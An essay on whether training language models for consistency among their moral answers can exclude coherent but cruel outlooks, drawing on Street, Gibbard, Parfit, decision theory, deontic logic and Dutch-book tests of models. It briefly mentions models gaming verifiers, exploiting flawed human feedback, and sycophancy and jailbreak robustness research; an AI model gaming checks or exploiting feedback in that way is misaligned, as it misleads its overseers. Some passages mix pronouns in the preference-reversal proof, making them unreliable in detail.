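# Coherent but monstrous moral outlooks and the limits of consistency training

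## Coherence, moral outlooks and training without labels

Consistency training methods teach a language model without telling it which answers are right. The developer gives the model many questions and rewards it when its answers agree with one another. Researchers have tried such methods on arithmetic, common misconceptions and, more recently, moral questions. The problem with using them on moral questions has little to do with computing: a consistent set of moral answers can still be monstrous. If a model answered a thousand questions about cruelty, promises and theft, and the reward measured only agreement among the answers, the answers of a perfectly consistent sadist would earn the full reward. He would approve of cruelty wherever it came up, and one principle would explain all his answers.

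Philosophers were arguing about people like this long before language models existed, because they wanted to know how much of morality a person could get from consistency alone, and the answer now matters to developers too. If consistency, or a related but stronger requirement, rules out the sadist, then training for it offers some protection against a model with monstrous moral views. Otherwise, the protection has to come from elsewhere, such as what the model learned before this training or human judgments added back in.

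### Consistency, coherence and ideal coherence

A moral outlook is a person's whole set of moral judgments, principles and aims. The term also covers the pattern of moral answers and choices that a model produces, whether or not the model has convictions. A monstrous outlook endorses what almost everyone judges to be grave cruelty or total disregard of others. This definition relies on common judgment so that people can agree on which outlooks are monstrous before they agree on what, if anything, makes them mistaken.

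Consistency is the absence of contradiction among a person's judgments, or between those judgments and the person's choices. A woman is inconsistent if she believes that keeping money one owes is always wrong, but also that she did nothing wrong in keeping the forty pounds she owed her brother. To be consistent, she must either give up the general rule or admit that she wronged her brother, but consistency alone doesn't determine which.

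An outlook is coherent when it is consistent and its parts also support one another, so that some of them explain or predict the rest. For example, a man might think that people should hand in lost wallets and should speak up when a cashier gives them too much change. The principle that one should not profit from other people's mistakes explains both judgments, and it predicts that he will think people should return money transferred to them by accident. By contrast, the beliefs that people should hand in lost wallets and that they should visit sick relatives are consistent, but neither supports the other.

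An ideally coherent person is fully consistent, knows all the relevant non-moral facts, and makes no errors in reasoning from his or her own values. Suppose a son who wants his elderly mother to be comfortable turns up the heating in her flat, unaware that her medicine makes heat dangerous for her. His ideally coherent counterpart cares about her just as much, but knows about the medicine and leaves the heating alone. No actual person meets this standard, but philosophers use it because it rules out an easy reply to the problem of the sadist, that anyone so cruel must be ignorant or muddled. The idealization corrects a person's factual beliefs and inferences but adds no new values, so it is an open question what moral outlook an ideally coherent sadist would have.

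### Realists, anti-realists and reflective equilibrium

How much that question matters depends partly on what moral claims are about. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone values, so that torturing a stranger for fun would still be wrong even if every living person came to approve of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the traditional definition of anti-realism as the denial that moral facts and properties exist independently of minds. Among anti-realists, Humean constructivists hold that a person's reasons are whatever follows from that person's own values, and that reason alone fixes no values for anybody. Expressivists hold that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude towards it, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact.

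The sadist is an immediate problem for constructivists. If reasons come from a person's own values, and the sadist's values are perfectly coherent, he seems to have good reason to do what he does. Constructivists would much rather find that coherence pushes anyone who values anything towards some concern for others. Realists can say that the sadist is mistaken, because on their view the wrongness of cruelty does not depend on what he values. But they still have to explain how people find out what is right, and a good part of the usual explanation is that people compare their judgments, notice conflicts, and work towards a coherent set. If someone could do all of this without error and still approve of torture, realists would have to explain why anyone else's coherent outlook is closer to the truth.

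The philosopher John Rawls gave the standard description of this procedure in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end point reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person starts from considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is well informed, calm, and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she may revise either one. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) takes an example from Rawls. The principle that whatever the majority wants is just seems plausible, but it conflicts with the firm judgment that no majority may override a person's freedom of conscience, so she revises the principle. In other cases, an attractive principle might lead her to drop a judgment she had never examined.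 In the wide version of the method, which Rawls favoured and the philosopher Norman Daniels developed, she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. She reaches equilibrium when her judgments and principles agree.

Most philosophers read reflective equilibrium as coherentist, meaning that a moral belief is justified by how well it fits with the rest of a person's beliefs, and no belief is immune to revision. Philosophers can use the method whether or not they believe in objective moral truth. The realist David Brink has argued that it can yield evidence of such truth, whereas Rawls described it as "a kind of psychology" that leaves open whether such truth exists. It is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, though critics have challenged it since the 1970s.

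### Why moral answers have no checker

Developers of language models came to coherence for more practical reasons. A computer program can mark a model's answers to some kinds of question. Training a model by reward is called *reinforcement learning*, and when a program does the marking, it is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the subjects where this works: algebra software can check a mathematical answer, tests can check code, a proof checker can check a step in formal logic, and a game has a winner. A model can still find tricks that pass the tests without solving the problem, but nobody has to judge its answer before it receives a reward.

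No rule-based verifier exists for the question of whether a nurse may lie to a dying patient. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) name this lack of verifiers as an obstacle to training models in moral argument. To build their training material, they took moral dilemmas from classic novels and wrote each one out as a situation and two duties. They then used a logic solver, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, to confirm that a person in that situation could fulfil either duty but not both. The solver can establish that a dilemma is a real conflict, but it cannot determine which duty should win. They had the model itself judge which of its arguments were better.

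The training set-up in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) divides grading in the same way. For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the model's final answer and compares it symbolically with the known solution. For a moral problem, the model under training reads the answer alongside written ethical criteria and classifies it as satisfying or violating them.

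People often do the marking instead. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) describes MoReBench, a benchmark that grades moral reasoning against expert-written rubrics. There are also very large collections of ordinary people's verdicts, such as the Commonsense Norm Bank, which holds about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments. Its creators released it as a record of what the participants thought, not as a standard for what is right. In both cases, a model's mark measures its agreement with certain people. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* that the people who supply such labels disagree with one another, and that moral norms differ between societies and change over time.

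It is not even certain that moral questions have definite answers. Alizadeh and colleagues give their models claims to mark true or false, such as the claim that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, use normative political statements as examples of items that a model cannot decisively label either way, and they would like a good method to give such statements a middling score. These choices conflict less than they seem to, since most people agree about quitting without notice and disagree about politics, but widespread agreement is not the same as having a way to check the answer.

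Another reason to train without human labels applies well beyond ethics. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) observe that human supervision becomes less reliable as tasks get harder, and that a model can learn to copy the mistakes in human demonstrations or exploit the flaws in human feedback. A developer who has no program to mark the answers, and does not fully trust people to mark them, can still use a computer to measure whether the answers agree with one another.

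### Training a model to agree with itself

The developer usually starts with a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In doing so, the model has picked up much of what people write about right and wrong. The developer then supplies questions without answers. One item in the tests by Alizadeh and colleagues reads, "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat", and the model must answer true or false to the claim that this was clearly wrong. The model proposes answers, and a scoring procedure measures how well they fit together. Some versions use the score as a reward. In others, the developer selects the answers that fit together best and trains the model to reproduce them.

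Wen and colleagues call their version Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It searches for the set of labels that a pretrained model can best predict from one another and that contradict one another least. They reason that a pretrained model already has rich concepts of truthfulness, helpfulness and the like, so a developer mainly needs to draw them out. Alizadeh and colleagues applied the same algorithm to moral concepts.

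In training without labels, the developer does not specify which answers are correct. People still influence the model, because they wrote the text it was pretrained on, and the developer chooses the questions and decides which pairs of answers count as contradictory.

Researchers use the word "consistency" for two different targets. One is that a model should give the same answer when someone asks the same question in a different way. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) pair a clean prompt, which contains just the question, with a wrapped prompt. The wrapped prompt adds something that ought to make no difference, such as a remark that the user favours a particular wrong answer, or a fictional frame around a dangerous request. They train the model to respond to the wrapped prompt as it would have responded to the clean one, by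 matching either the words of its reply or its internal activity as it processes the prompt. Because the standard is the model's own clean answer, the training makes a good answer more robust to such additions but can't replace a bad one. Irpan and colleagues say that it teaches no new good behaviour.

In arithmetic it is obvious which additions to a prompt are irrelevant, but in ethics this can itself be a moral question. If someone asks whether he may read his sister's diary, adding that he is fairly sure it is fine doesn't change the case, but adding that she has been talking about suicide does. A developer who trains a model to ignore the first kind of addition and take the second into account has already made some moral judgments.

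The other target, which ICM uses, is that answers to different questions should fit together. The answers should not contradict each other, so a model should not mark response A as better than response B and also B as better than A. They should also be predictable from one another. If a model answers that it is impolite to quit a job with no notice, one can guess its answer about cancelling on a dinner host at the last minute, and a set of answers scores well when each is easy to guess from all the others. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) similarly define coherence as the probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers. They present it as a generalization of the older demand for stability under small changes, and they link it to philosophy by treating reflective equilibrium as a description of where optimizing for coherence might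 end.

The parallel is real, but the two notions of fit differ. When Rawls's reasoner finds that a principle supports a judgment, she takes the principle to explain why the judgment is right. A model's answers can predict one another because one explains why the other is right, or merely because people who write one tend to write the other.

Validity differs from both targets: a judgment is valid if it is right by some standard other than its agreement with the model's other judgments. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues test consistency and validity separately. They count a verdict as consistent if it stays the same when they reverse the order of the options, and they assess validity by whether the verdict withstands a user's slanted premises and matches the accepted moral of a fable.

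Philosophers who ask whether a coherent outlook must be decent have mostly considered three imaginary characters. The ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, wants above all to make others suffer, and his aims, beliefs and choices fit together without contradiction. The consistent egoist treats his own good as his only reason to act, so other people's pain counts for him only when it affects his own life. The fanatic, in the philosopher R. M. Hare's sense, is devoted to an ideal that requires others to suffer, and he holds to it even when he imagines himself as the victim.

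## The ideally coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard introduced the ideally coherent Caligula in *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), a reply to the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard. She had argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992) that anyone who acts for reasons must, to be consistent, value the humanity of other people. If she was right, someone who valued only other people's suffering would have to contradict himself somewhere, and Gibbard's Caligula is a challenge to find the contradiction. The character shares little with the real Caligula, Rome's third emperor, beyond a name and a reputation for cruelty. Blakemore suggests in *Was Caligula mad—or just misunderstood?* (2024) that even the reputation may deserve another look.

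In her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Sharon Street calls Caligula and others like him "ideally coherent eccentrics". Street is a Humean constructivist, so on her view Caligula's reasons come from his own cruel values, which makes him an awkward case for her. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a familiar complaint that constructivism gives people both too many reasons and too few. According to the complaint, it wrongly gives Caligula a reason to torture people, and wrongly implies that someone who could save a drowning child without any sacrifice has no reason to do so if they don't see one.

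### Building him step by step

The ideally coherent Caligula wants others to suffer for its own sake, and he wants this above everything else, so nobody can talk him out of it by offering a better way to reach some further goal. In some versions of the example he tortures people for fun, but that Caligula would have a reason to go to the theatre instead if it amused him more. Similarly, a tyrant who tortures prisoners to frighten his rivals can stop once the rivals are dead.

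He also knows every relevant non-moral fact. A lot of cruelty depends on false beliefs. A slave owner may think that the people he whips hardly feel it, and a torturer may think that his prisoner knows where a bomb is. Caligula makes no such mistakes, and he chooses burning because he knows exactly how much it hurts. Some readers will feel that anyone who truly grasped another person's agony would want it to end. They have reason to reject the example at this step, because it assumes that Caligula can have this knowledge without sympathy.

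Next, he makes no errors in reasoning. His preferences aren't circular, and he takes the necessary means to his ends. Street already builds the second requirement into her theory of reasons. In her example, someone judges that she must get to Rome immediately but doesn't realise that she can only get there by plane. According to Street, this person still has a reason to take a plane, because judging that one must reach a goal includes judging that one has reason to take the necessary means, whatever they are. By the same logic, Caligula has a reason to take the means necessary to cause the most suffering, even if he hasn't noticed that they are necessary. An error-free Caligula does notice, so correcting his mistakes about means makes him more dangerous.

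The last stipulation is that he has no other wish, hidden or open, that conflicts with his aim. In real people, such wishes often give them a reason to stop being cruel. A man who enjoys bullying his employees may want his daughter's admiration much more. Street resolves conflicts like this by asking which judgment a person holds more deeply. In her example, someone with a nut allergy judges that she should eat a bowl of chili and also that she should live a long and healthy life, but the chili contains nuts. The judgment about a long life wins because it supports, and draws support from, many more of her other judgments. The bully's wish for his daughter's admiration might win in the same way. Caligula has no wish that could override his cruelty, because cruelty is what he values most deeply.

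Giving Caligula an equally strong opposing conviction wouldn't make him decent. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* considers a diner who judges that she ought to choose the soup over the salad and that she ought to choose the salad over the soup. She holds both judgments equally weakly and knows she can't have both dishes. The paper argues that, on Street's view, neither counts as a genuine judgment, so she has no reason to choose either dish. If that is right, a Caligula who was equally convinced that he ought to torture people and that he ought not to would lose his reason to torture them without gaining a reason to leave them alone.

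With all four stipulations in place, Caligula's outlook is coherent as well as consistent, because a single aim explains everything he chooses.

### The grass-counter and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Street discusses Caligula alongside two older characters. One, from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, is an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls expects us to look for some other explanation first, such as that the man is afraid of people and counts grass to avoid them. But if he really enjoys nothing else, and nobody can change him, Rawls accepts that a good life for him is built around counting grass. Most readers can accept this too, perhaps with some pity, because he does no harm.

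Derek Parfit introduced the other character in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). This man cares about his own pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about any that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and knows the operation will hurt as much as it would on any other day. Parfit thought this man was plainly irrational, even though his beliefs and preferences don't contradict one another.

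Street defends the man by asking what he would be like. As Richard Chappell explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she distinguishes two ways of imagining him. In the first, his preferences change at midnight. He wakes up on Tuesday horrified by what he has arranged and tries to cancel it, almost as if two people were fighting over one body. In the second, he stays indifferent through Tuesday, even during the operation. Street suggests that he would then feel the pain but remain calm, and so wouldn't suffer from it in the ordinary way. Chappell compares him to a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals. Described like this, he no longer seems obviously irrational.

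Chappell objects that Street has changed the example. If the man is calm on Tuesdays, then pain on Tuesdays isn't as bad for him, and he is sensibly scheduling it for the day when he will suffer least. To find out whether he is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays as such, Chappell offers him a choice. A machine will make him suffer either moderately on Wednesday or intensely on Tuesday, and if he chooses Tuesday, it will trick him into thinking it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

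Street's method of filling in the details has a similar limit when she applies it to Caligula. More detail can make the Tuesday man seem reasonable because it changes how much he suffers, but Caligula's victims suffer just as much however strange or calm his mind turns out to be.

### Three verdicts

On Street's theory, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if the judgment that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. Suppose Caligula could push a stranger into a fire. He judges that the pain this would cause is a reason to push, and none of his other judgments count against that one, so the pain is a reason for him to push. If he somehow came to judge that the pain was a reason to hold back, that judgment would fail the same test. Street therefore accepts that he has no reason of his own to hold back.

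The same test gives the opposite result for almost anyone else. A bystander who judges that the stranger's pain is a reason to intervene will find that this judgment fits with her other values. The blog post *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), which summarises a paper by Street with the same title, lists this among her replies to the charge that her view is repugnant. Caligula's reasons give us no reason to help him, and we can condemn him and prevent him from acting. But Street can't say that everyone has a reason to stop him whatever they value, because on her view a guard who shared his aim would have none.

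Street also separates moral reasons from a person's reasons overall, as a commenter called Angra Mainyu notes under exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013). This would let her call Caligula's acts immoral while denying that he has any reason to avoid them. The commenter thinks the separation may raise a problem, because if the acts are immoral regardless of anyone's values, then some moral truths don't depend on what people value, even though truths about reasons do.

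Realists think Street still leaves out something most people believe, which Hopster (2017) describes in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* as the intuition that torturing innocent people for fun is wrong no matter what the torturer thinks or feels. Hopster builds on Street's view and questions how consistently people treat morality as objective. In the experiments he reviews, researchers typically describe a disagreement and ask whether at least one side must be mistaken. In a 2013 study by Wright and colleagues, most participants classed both first-trimester abortion and robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as moral issues, but they treated abortion as objective in only 15% of cases, compared with 60% to 85% for the robbery. This helps Street with controversial questions, but probably not much with Caligula, since torturing strangers is surely more like the robbery.

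Hopster suggests that to explain why morality seems objective, anti-realists can appeal to judgments that hold from every standpoint, instead of judgments that are true independently of all standpoints. Caligula makes this difficult too, because the judgment that torture is wrong doesn't hold from his standpoint. It could count as objective only if we considered a narrower range of standpoints, such as those that real people occupy.

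Gibbard is also an anti-realist, but he can say straightforwardly that Caligula ought not to torture people. On his version of expressivism, thinking about what someone ought to do is thinking about what to do in that person's circumstances, and the answer is a kind of plan. People sometimes make plans for situations in which they would want something different. Before a party, a woman might decide to hand over her keys if she gets drunk and wants to drive home. She knows she may not want to hand them over then, but she plans with the values she has now. Similarly, we can imagine being in Caligula's position, with his desires and lack of sympathy, and plan not to torture anyone. When we say he ought not to do it, we express that plan. His coherence is irrelevant because the plan comes from our outlook, not his. In later lectures, Gibbard (2008) treats the use of moral intuitions more generally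 as indispensable to people's lives as planners.

But Caligula can make plans for us too. He might imagine being a nurse on a night shift and plan to withhold her patients' morphine. On Gibbard's account, he would then be judging that the nurse ought to withhold it, in the same sense that we judge he ought to stop. Each side can call the other mistaken, and there is no further fact they could both consult to find out who is right. An expressivist can fairly reply that asking which plan is really right is just asking again what to do, which we have already answered, but this gives Caligula no reason to change his mind.

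In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argues that there are truths about what people have reason to want and do, and that these truths don't depend on anyone's desires. One of his main examples is a person who knows that he will be in agony in the future, thinks about this clearly and carefully, and still has no desire to avoid it. If all reasons came from desires, he might have no reason to take even a free and harmless painkiller. Parfit found this impossible to believe, and concluded that what agony is like gives people a reason to avoid it, whatever they want. He thought that other people's suffering gives us reasons too. On this view, Caligula has a reason to stop, and his outlook is mistaken about that even though it is perfectly consistent.

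Parfit criticised Street and Gibbard, among others, and claimed that nothing would matter if there were no objective truths of this kind. *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), edited by Peter Singer, contains replies from several of these philosophers.

His verdict on Caligula is the closest of the three to what most people would want to say, but the hardest to support. This is because, like any realist, he has to explain why our judgments about agony are more reliable than Caligula's. Street argues that realists can't do this, because evolution shaped what people value and had no tendency to lead them towards truths independent of their values. If our values matched those truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence.

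Parfit accepted that it would be hard to believe people could recognise moral truths if they would still disagree deeply in ideal conditions, where they knew all the facts, reasoned carefully and were free from distorting influences. Caligula looks like someone who would disagree even in those conditions. Parfit could reply that wanting others to suffer is itself a distorting influence. But then ideal conditions would involve more than information and good reasoning, and Parfit would need some other way to tell which desires distort a person's judgment.

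Learning the moral truth might not stop Caligula. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that even if there are mind-independent truths about what we ought to do, and we know many of them, this knowledge doesn't settle what to do. Caligula might accept that he ought to stop, treat this as one more fact about the world, and carry on. He would then be inconsistent in at least one sense, because his choices would conflict with his own judgment. But the conflict would arise only because he had accepted a new moral claim that nothing in his previous outlook required him to accept.

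### Could anyone really be like this?

Some people doubt that an ideally coherent Caligula is possible. When they try to imagine him, they picture a human being with mixed feelings, perhaps a bored emperor who laughs at executions and sleeps badly afterwards. One could appeal to such a man's better feelings.

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper argues that people who inflict harm brutalise themselves, because they accumulate experiences and memories of aggression that disrupt the coherence of the self much as harm from outside does. If so, a practising sadist might not stay coherent for long.

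This is a good reason to doubt that a human Caligula could last, but it depends on how cruelty affects human minds. A different kind of creature might have the same memories and be unharmed by them. Piper is also concerned with whether a self holds together, which isn't quite the same as whether its aims are consistent, since a person with consistent aims can still fall apart under stress.

Street replies to doubts about whether we can imagine such a Caligula by asking us to fill in more details. She accepts that it is hard to see how a human being could have only this one aim, and thinks that a creature who could will seem alien once we describe him. We might imagine a solitary species that evolved to feed on a chemical other animals release when in pain. Over millions of years, its members came to value the pain for its own sake. A member of this species has never had a friend or felt guilty,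 and he isn't suppressing any kinder impulse. According to the summary in *Objectivity and Truth*, Street expects Caligula's reasons to become less counterintuitive when we imagine him this vividly.

Angra Mainyu raises the possibility that creatures like Caligula aren't moral agents, and are more like very intelligent sharks. That would change how we feel about him, and perhaps whether we blame him or think him wicked, but it wouldn't make his aims inconsistent. To show that he is impossible, a critic has to find a contradiction, as Korsgaard and other Kantians have tried to do, rather than just point out that he is hard to imagine.

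Easily imagining an ideally coherent Caligula doesn't prove that he is possible. People can look at a drawing of an impossible staircase for some time before noticing anything wrong. A formal proof that his preferences are consistent is better evidence, though it only covers the kinds of consistency it defines.

### Coherence without decency

If an ideally coherent Caligula is possible, coherence does not entail decency, because an entailment has to hold in every possible case. This is true even if nobody has ever met such a person and almost all coherent outlooks are decent. A model's coherence therefore can't guarantee developers that its moral answers are decent, although it could still be some evidence that they are.

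Anti-realists don't have to approve of Caligula. When Street says that he has a reason to torture people, she is describing what follows from his values, which she can still hate. Similarly, a chess player can see that her opponent has a good reason to attack her king and still do everything she can to prevent it. Gibbard goes further and says that Caligula ought to stop. People who object that anti-realism makes torture acceptable are confusing what Caligula has reason to do with what the rest of us have reason to accept.

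The example also doesn't show that people or creatures like Caligula are likely. According to *Objectivity and Truth*, Street's first reply to the charge of repugnance is that Caligula's beliefs and values would have to be in perfect harmony, and that probably no actual human being meets this condition. Cruel people usually care about other things too, which may give them reasons to be less cruel. Becoming more coherent might therefore often make humans more decent, but this would be because of the other values they already have.

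In an essay about why anti-realists should bother with systematic ethics, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that if there is no moral truth for reflection to discover, reflection could go in any direction, even towards filling the world with bricks. He also considers someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This person could become coherent by dropping any one of the three preferences. Each choice would make him a different coherent person and require him to give up something he cared about, and the demand for coherence doesn't determine which he should make.

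The same is true of someone with both kind and cruel values. Suppose a man cares about his neighbours but also loves to humiliate them. He could become coherent by giving up the humiliation or by ceasing to care. If he keeps whichever value he holds more deeply, as Street's rule about conflicts suggests, the outcome depends on what he was like at the start.

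## What formal consistency tests let through

The ideally coherent Caligula passes the formal tests that decision theorists and logicians use to check whether someone's preferences or duties are consistent. The short proofs of this work because the tests check only how preferences or duties relate to one another, and a cruel outlook can have the same structure as a kind one.

### Preferences and their reversal

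In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences over outcomes and lotteries, where a lottery gives each of several outcomes some probability. They started from four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C. Continuity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she is indifferent between B and some gamble between A and C. Independence requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same thing either way.

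Anyone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if she had given every outcome a number, called its utility, and always picked the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Conversely, anyone who ranks options by expected utility satisfies the axioms.

Someone who ranks everything in exactly the opposite order can compare any two options that she can, so his preferences are complete. If he prefers A to B and B to C, then she prefers C to B and B to A. Her preferences are transitive, so she prefers C to A, which means he prefers A to C and his preferences are transitive too. If she finds a gamble exactly as good as B, so does he. And if giving two options the same 70% chance of some other outcome doesn't change her preference between them, it doesn't change his.

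Utilities give a quicker proof. If her utility function is u, his is minus u. The expected value of minus u is minus the expected value of u, so whenever one lottery has a higher expected utility than another for her, it has a lower one for him. He still ranks lotteries by expected utility, so he satisfies the axioms too. A test based only on these axioms therefore cannot pass a benevolent person and fail her exact opposite.

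Suppose a stranger could be well, have a headache, or be in agony. A fourth option is a lottery, a coin toss between being well and being in agony. A benevolent agent and Caligula might value these options as follows.

| Option | Benevolent agent | Caligula |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger is well | 100 | −100 |
| The stranger has a headache | 90 | −90 |
| Coin toss between well and agony | 50 | −50 |
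| The stranger is in agony | 0 | 0 |

Inconsistent preferences can cost a person money. Imagine a Caligula who prefers burning a prisoner to drowning him, drowning him to starving him, and starving him to burning him. A trader could charge Caligula a small fee for each switch and bring him back to his original plan with less money. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

To see whether a trader could do this to either agent in the table, suppose each agent values a pound at one unit of utility. The benevolent agent wants money to buy medicine for other people, and Caligula wants it to pay for more torture. The trader offers to move the benevolent agent from the headache to the stranger being well, then to the coin toss, and then back to the headache. She will pay at most £10 for the first swap, because it raises her utility from 90 to 100. She must receive at least £50 to accept the coin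 toss, and will then pay at most £40 to return to the headache. The trader collects at most £50 and pays out at least £50, so he can't make a profit.

If the trader tries the same route with Caligula, the payments change direction. Caligula needs at least £10 to let the stranger get well, pays at most £50 for the coin toss, and needs at least £40 to go back to the headache. Again, the trader can at best break even. This is true of any round trip, because the most that either agent will pay for a swap is the difference in utility between the two options, and these differences sum to zero over the trip.

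Escaping the trader wouldn't make the muddled Caligula any kinder, since he would go on killing prisoners whichever preference he dropped.

Even decent people can violate the axioms. Consider a woman who prefers a warm house to a cold one but would accept the cold house to avoid any risk of torturing a child, however small. No gamble between the warm house and the torture is exactly as good to her as the cold house, so she violates continuity. A father who can't say which of his two children's deaths would be worse, and who isn't indifferent either, violates completeness. Steele and Stefánsson's *Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. Most decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other axioms. The entry describes decision theory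 as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside what people should want.

Tests of language models can be stricter. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) checks completeness with pairs of options from several fields, including ethics, and counts an answer of "undecidable" or "incomparable" as a violation. Caligula would do well on these questions because he only has to work out which option hurts more.

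### Obligations and ideal worlds

Moral outlooks also contain duties, which are the subject of deontic logic. In the usual treatment, as Warmke explains in *From Ideal Worlds to Ideality*, something is obligatory if it is true in all the ideal possible worlds and forbidden if it is true in none of them. A possible world is a complete way things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* points out that this approach ranks worlds only by sorting them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The logic doesn't determine which worlds are acceptable.

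Suppose only two things can vary, whether a stranger burns and whether it rains, so there are four possible worlds. A decent code might treat the two worlds where the stranger doesn't burn as ideal. Caligula's code treats the other two as ideal, so under it the stranger's burning is obligatory, and rain is neither obligatory nor forbidden.

Caligula's code would be inconsistent only if it made something and its opposite both obligatory. The stranger, for example, would then have to both burn and not burn in every ideal world. No possible world is like that, so the code can't contain such a conflict as long as Caligula has at least one ideal world. The logic also requires obligations to carry over through inferences. If it is obligatory that the stranger burns, and obligatory that someone lights a fire if he burns, then it must be obligatory that someone lights a fire. Caligula's code meets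 this requirement too, because if the stranger burns in a world, and someone lights a fire there if he burns, then someone lights a fire in that world. Neither argument depends on what the ideal worlds are like, so any choice of ideal worlds gives a consistent code, provided there is at least one.

Swapping "obligatory" and "forbidden" in a decent moral code can produce an inconsistent one, so it isn't a reliable way to construct Caligula's code. Suppose a nurse's code forbids her to give a patient two particular drugs together but allows her to give either one alone. After the swap, she must give both drugs, but has no obligation to give the first and none to give the second. This is impossible in standard deontic logic, because she gives the first drug in every world where she gives both. The swap also breaks the logic for trivial truths. Standard deontic logic makes "it rains or it doesn't"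 obligatory because it is true in every world, but the swap would forbid it.

Warmke offers a revised account on which such trivial truths need not be obligatory. Such revisions don't affect the code that Caligula builds from his own ideal worlds, because a code that satisfies all the standard rules also satisfies any smaller set of them. A cruel nurse can likewise treat the worlds where the patient gets both drugs as ideal. She then has duties to give both drugs, to give the first, and to give the second, with no contradiction.

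Deontic logic can detect conflicting duties. If a doctor believes she must keep a patient's secret and must also warn his wife, and she can't do both, there is no possible world in which she meets all her obligations. But the conflict might be a real moral dilemma rather than a mistake. *Deontic Logic*, a survey chapter, says the earliest systems are unsuitable for analysing how people reason about norms because they ruled out all such conflicts. It adds that logicians no longer regard the "standard" system as a standard. If conscientious people sometimes face real dilemmas, a strict consistency test will fail some of them and pass Caligula, who has only one principle and so no conflict between principles.

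Requiring more structure doesn't help much. Sayre-McCord (1985), in *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, calls a moral theory coherent if its principles never conflict, if justification connects them all, and if it answers every moral question it recognises. Utilitarianism meets these conditions because one principle, maximizing the good, settles every conflict, justifies every lesser rule and answers every question. The principle of maximizing suffering would do the same. Sayre-McCord accepts that a theory could be coherent without producing a single attractive moral judgment. He also thinks people's moral intuitions most probably support conflicting principles, and he argues that a theory's coherence is overwhelming evidence that it is wrong. Even if that argument fails, a theory with one cruel principle can score better on coherence than the untidy views of most decent people.

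### Sure-loss tests need no labels

Developers can use similar tests on language models without knowing the right answers. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) suggests building them from theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which say that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective would explain it. A developer generates artificial choices, collects the model's responses, and calculates how far they depart from the axioms. If the model passes, no further test of the same responses can show that it is irrational by that standard. But Andrews warns that even if a model satisfies all the axioms, its beliefs and utility function "could be terrible".

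One of his proposals uses a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, whatever happens, for someone who bets at their stated probabilities. De Finetti proved that a person's stated probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against that person.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tried this on fifteen models in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked each model, in separate sessions, for the probability that a share's next-day return would be within various ranges. In one particularly incoherent case, the model gave a 40.00% chance of a small fall, a 38.33% chance of a small rise, and an 81.67% chance of one or the other. The last figure should have been 78.33%.

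A trader could exploit this by paying 78.33p in total for two bets, one that pays £1 after a small fall and another that pays £1 after a small rise. He could then sell a bet that pays £1 after either, for 81.67p. After a small fall or rise, he receives £1 and pays out £1, and otherwise no bet pays anything. He keeps 3.34p whatever happens. To measure incoherence across a whole set of forecasts, Andrews and Sarkar used a computer to find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per pound staked. The average ranged from about 0.2p for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20p for Mistral Small 3.2.

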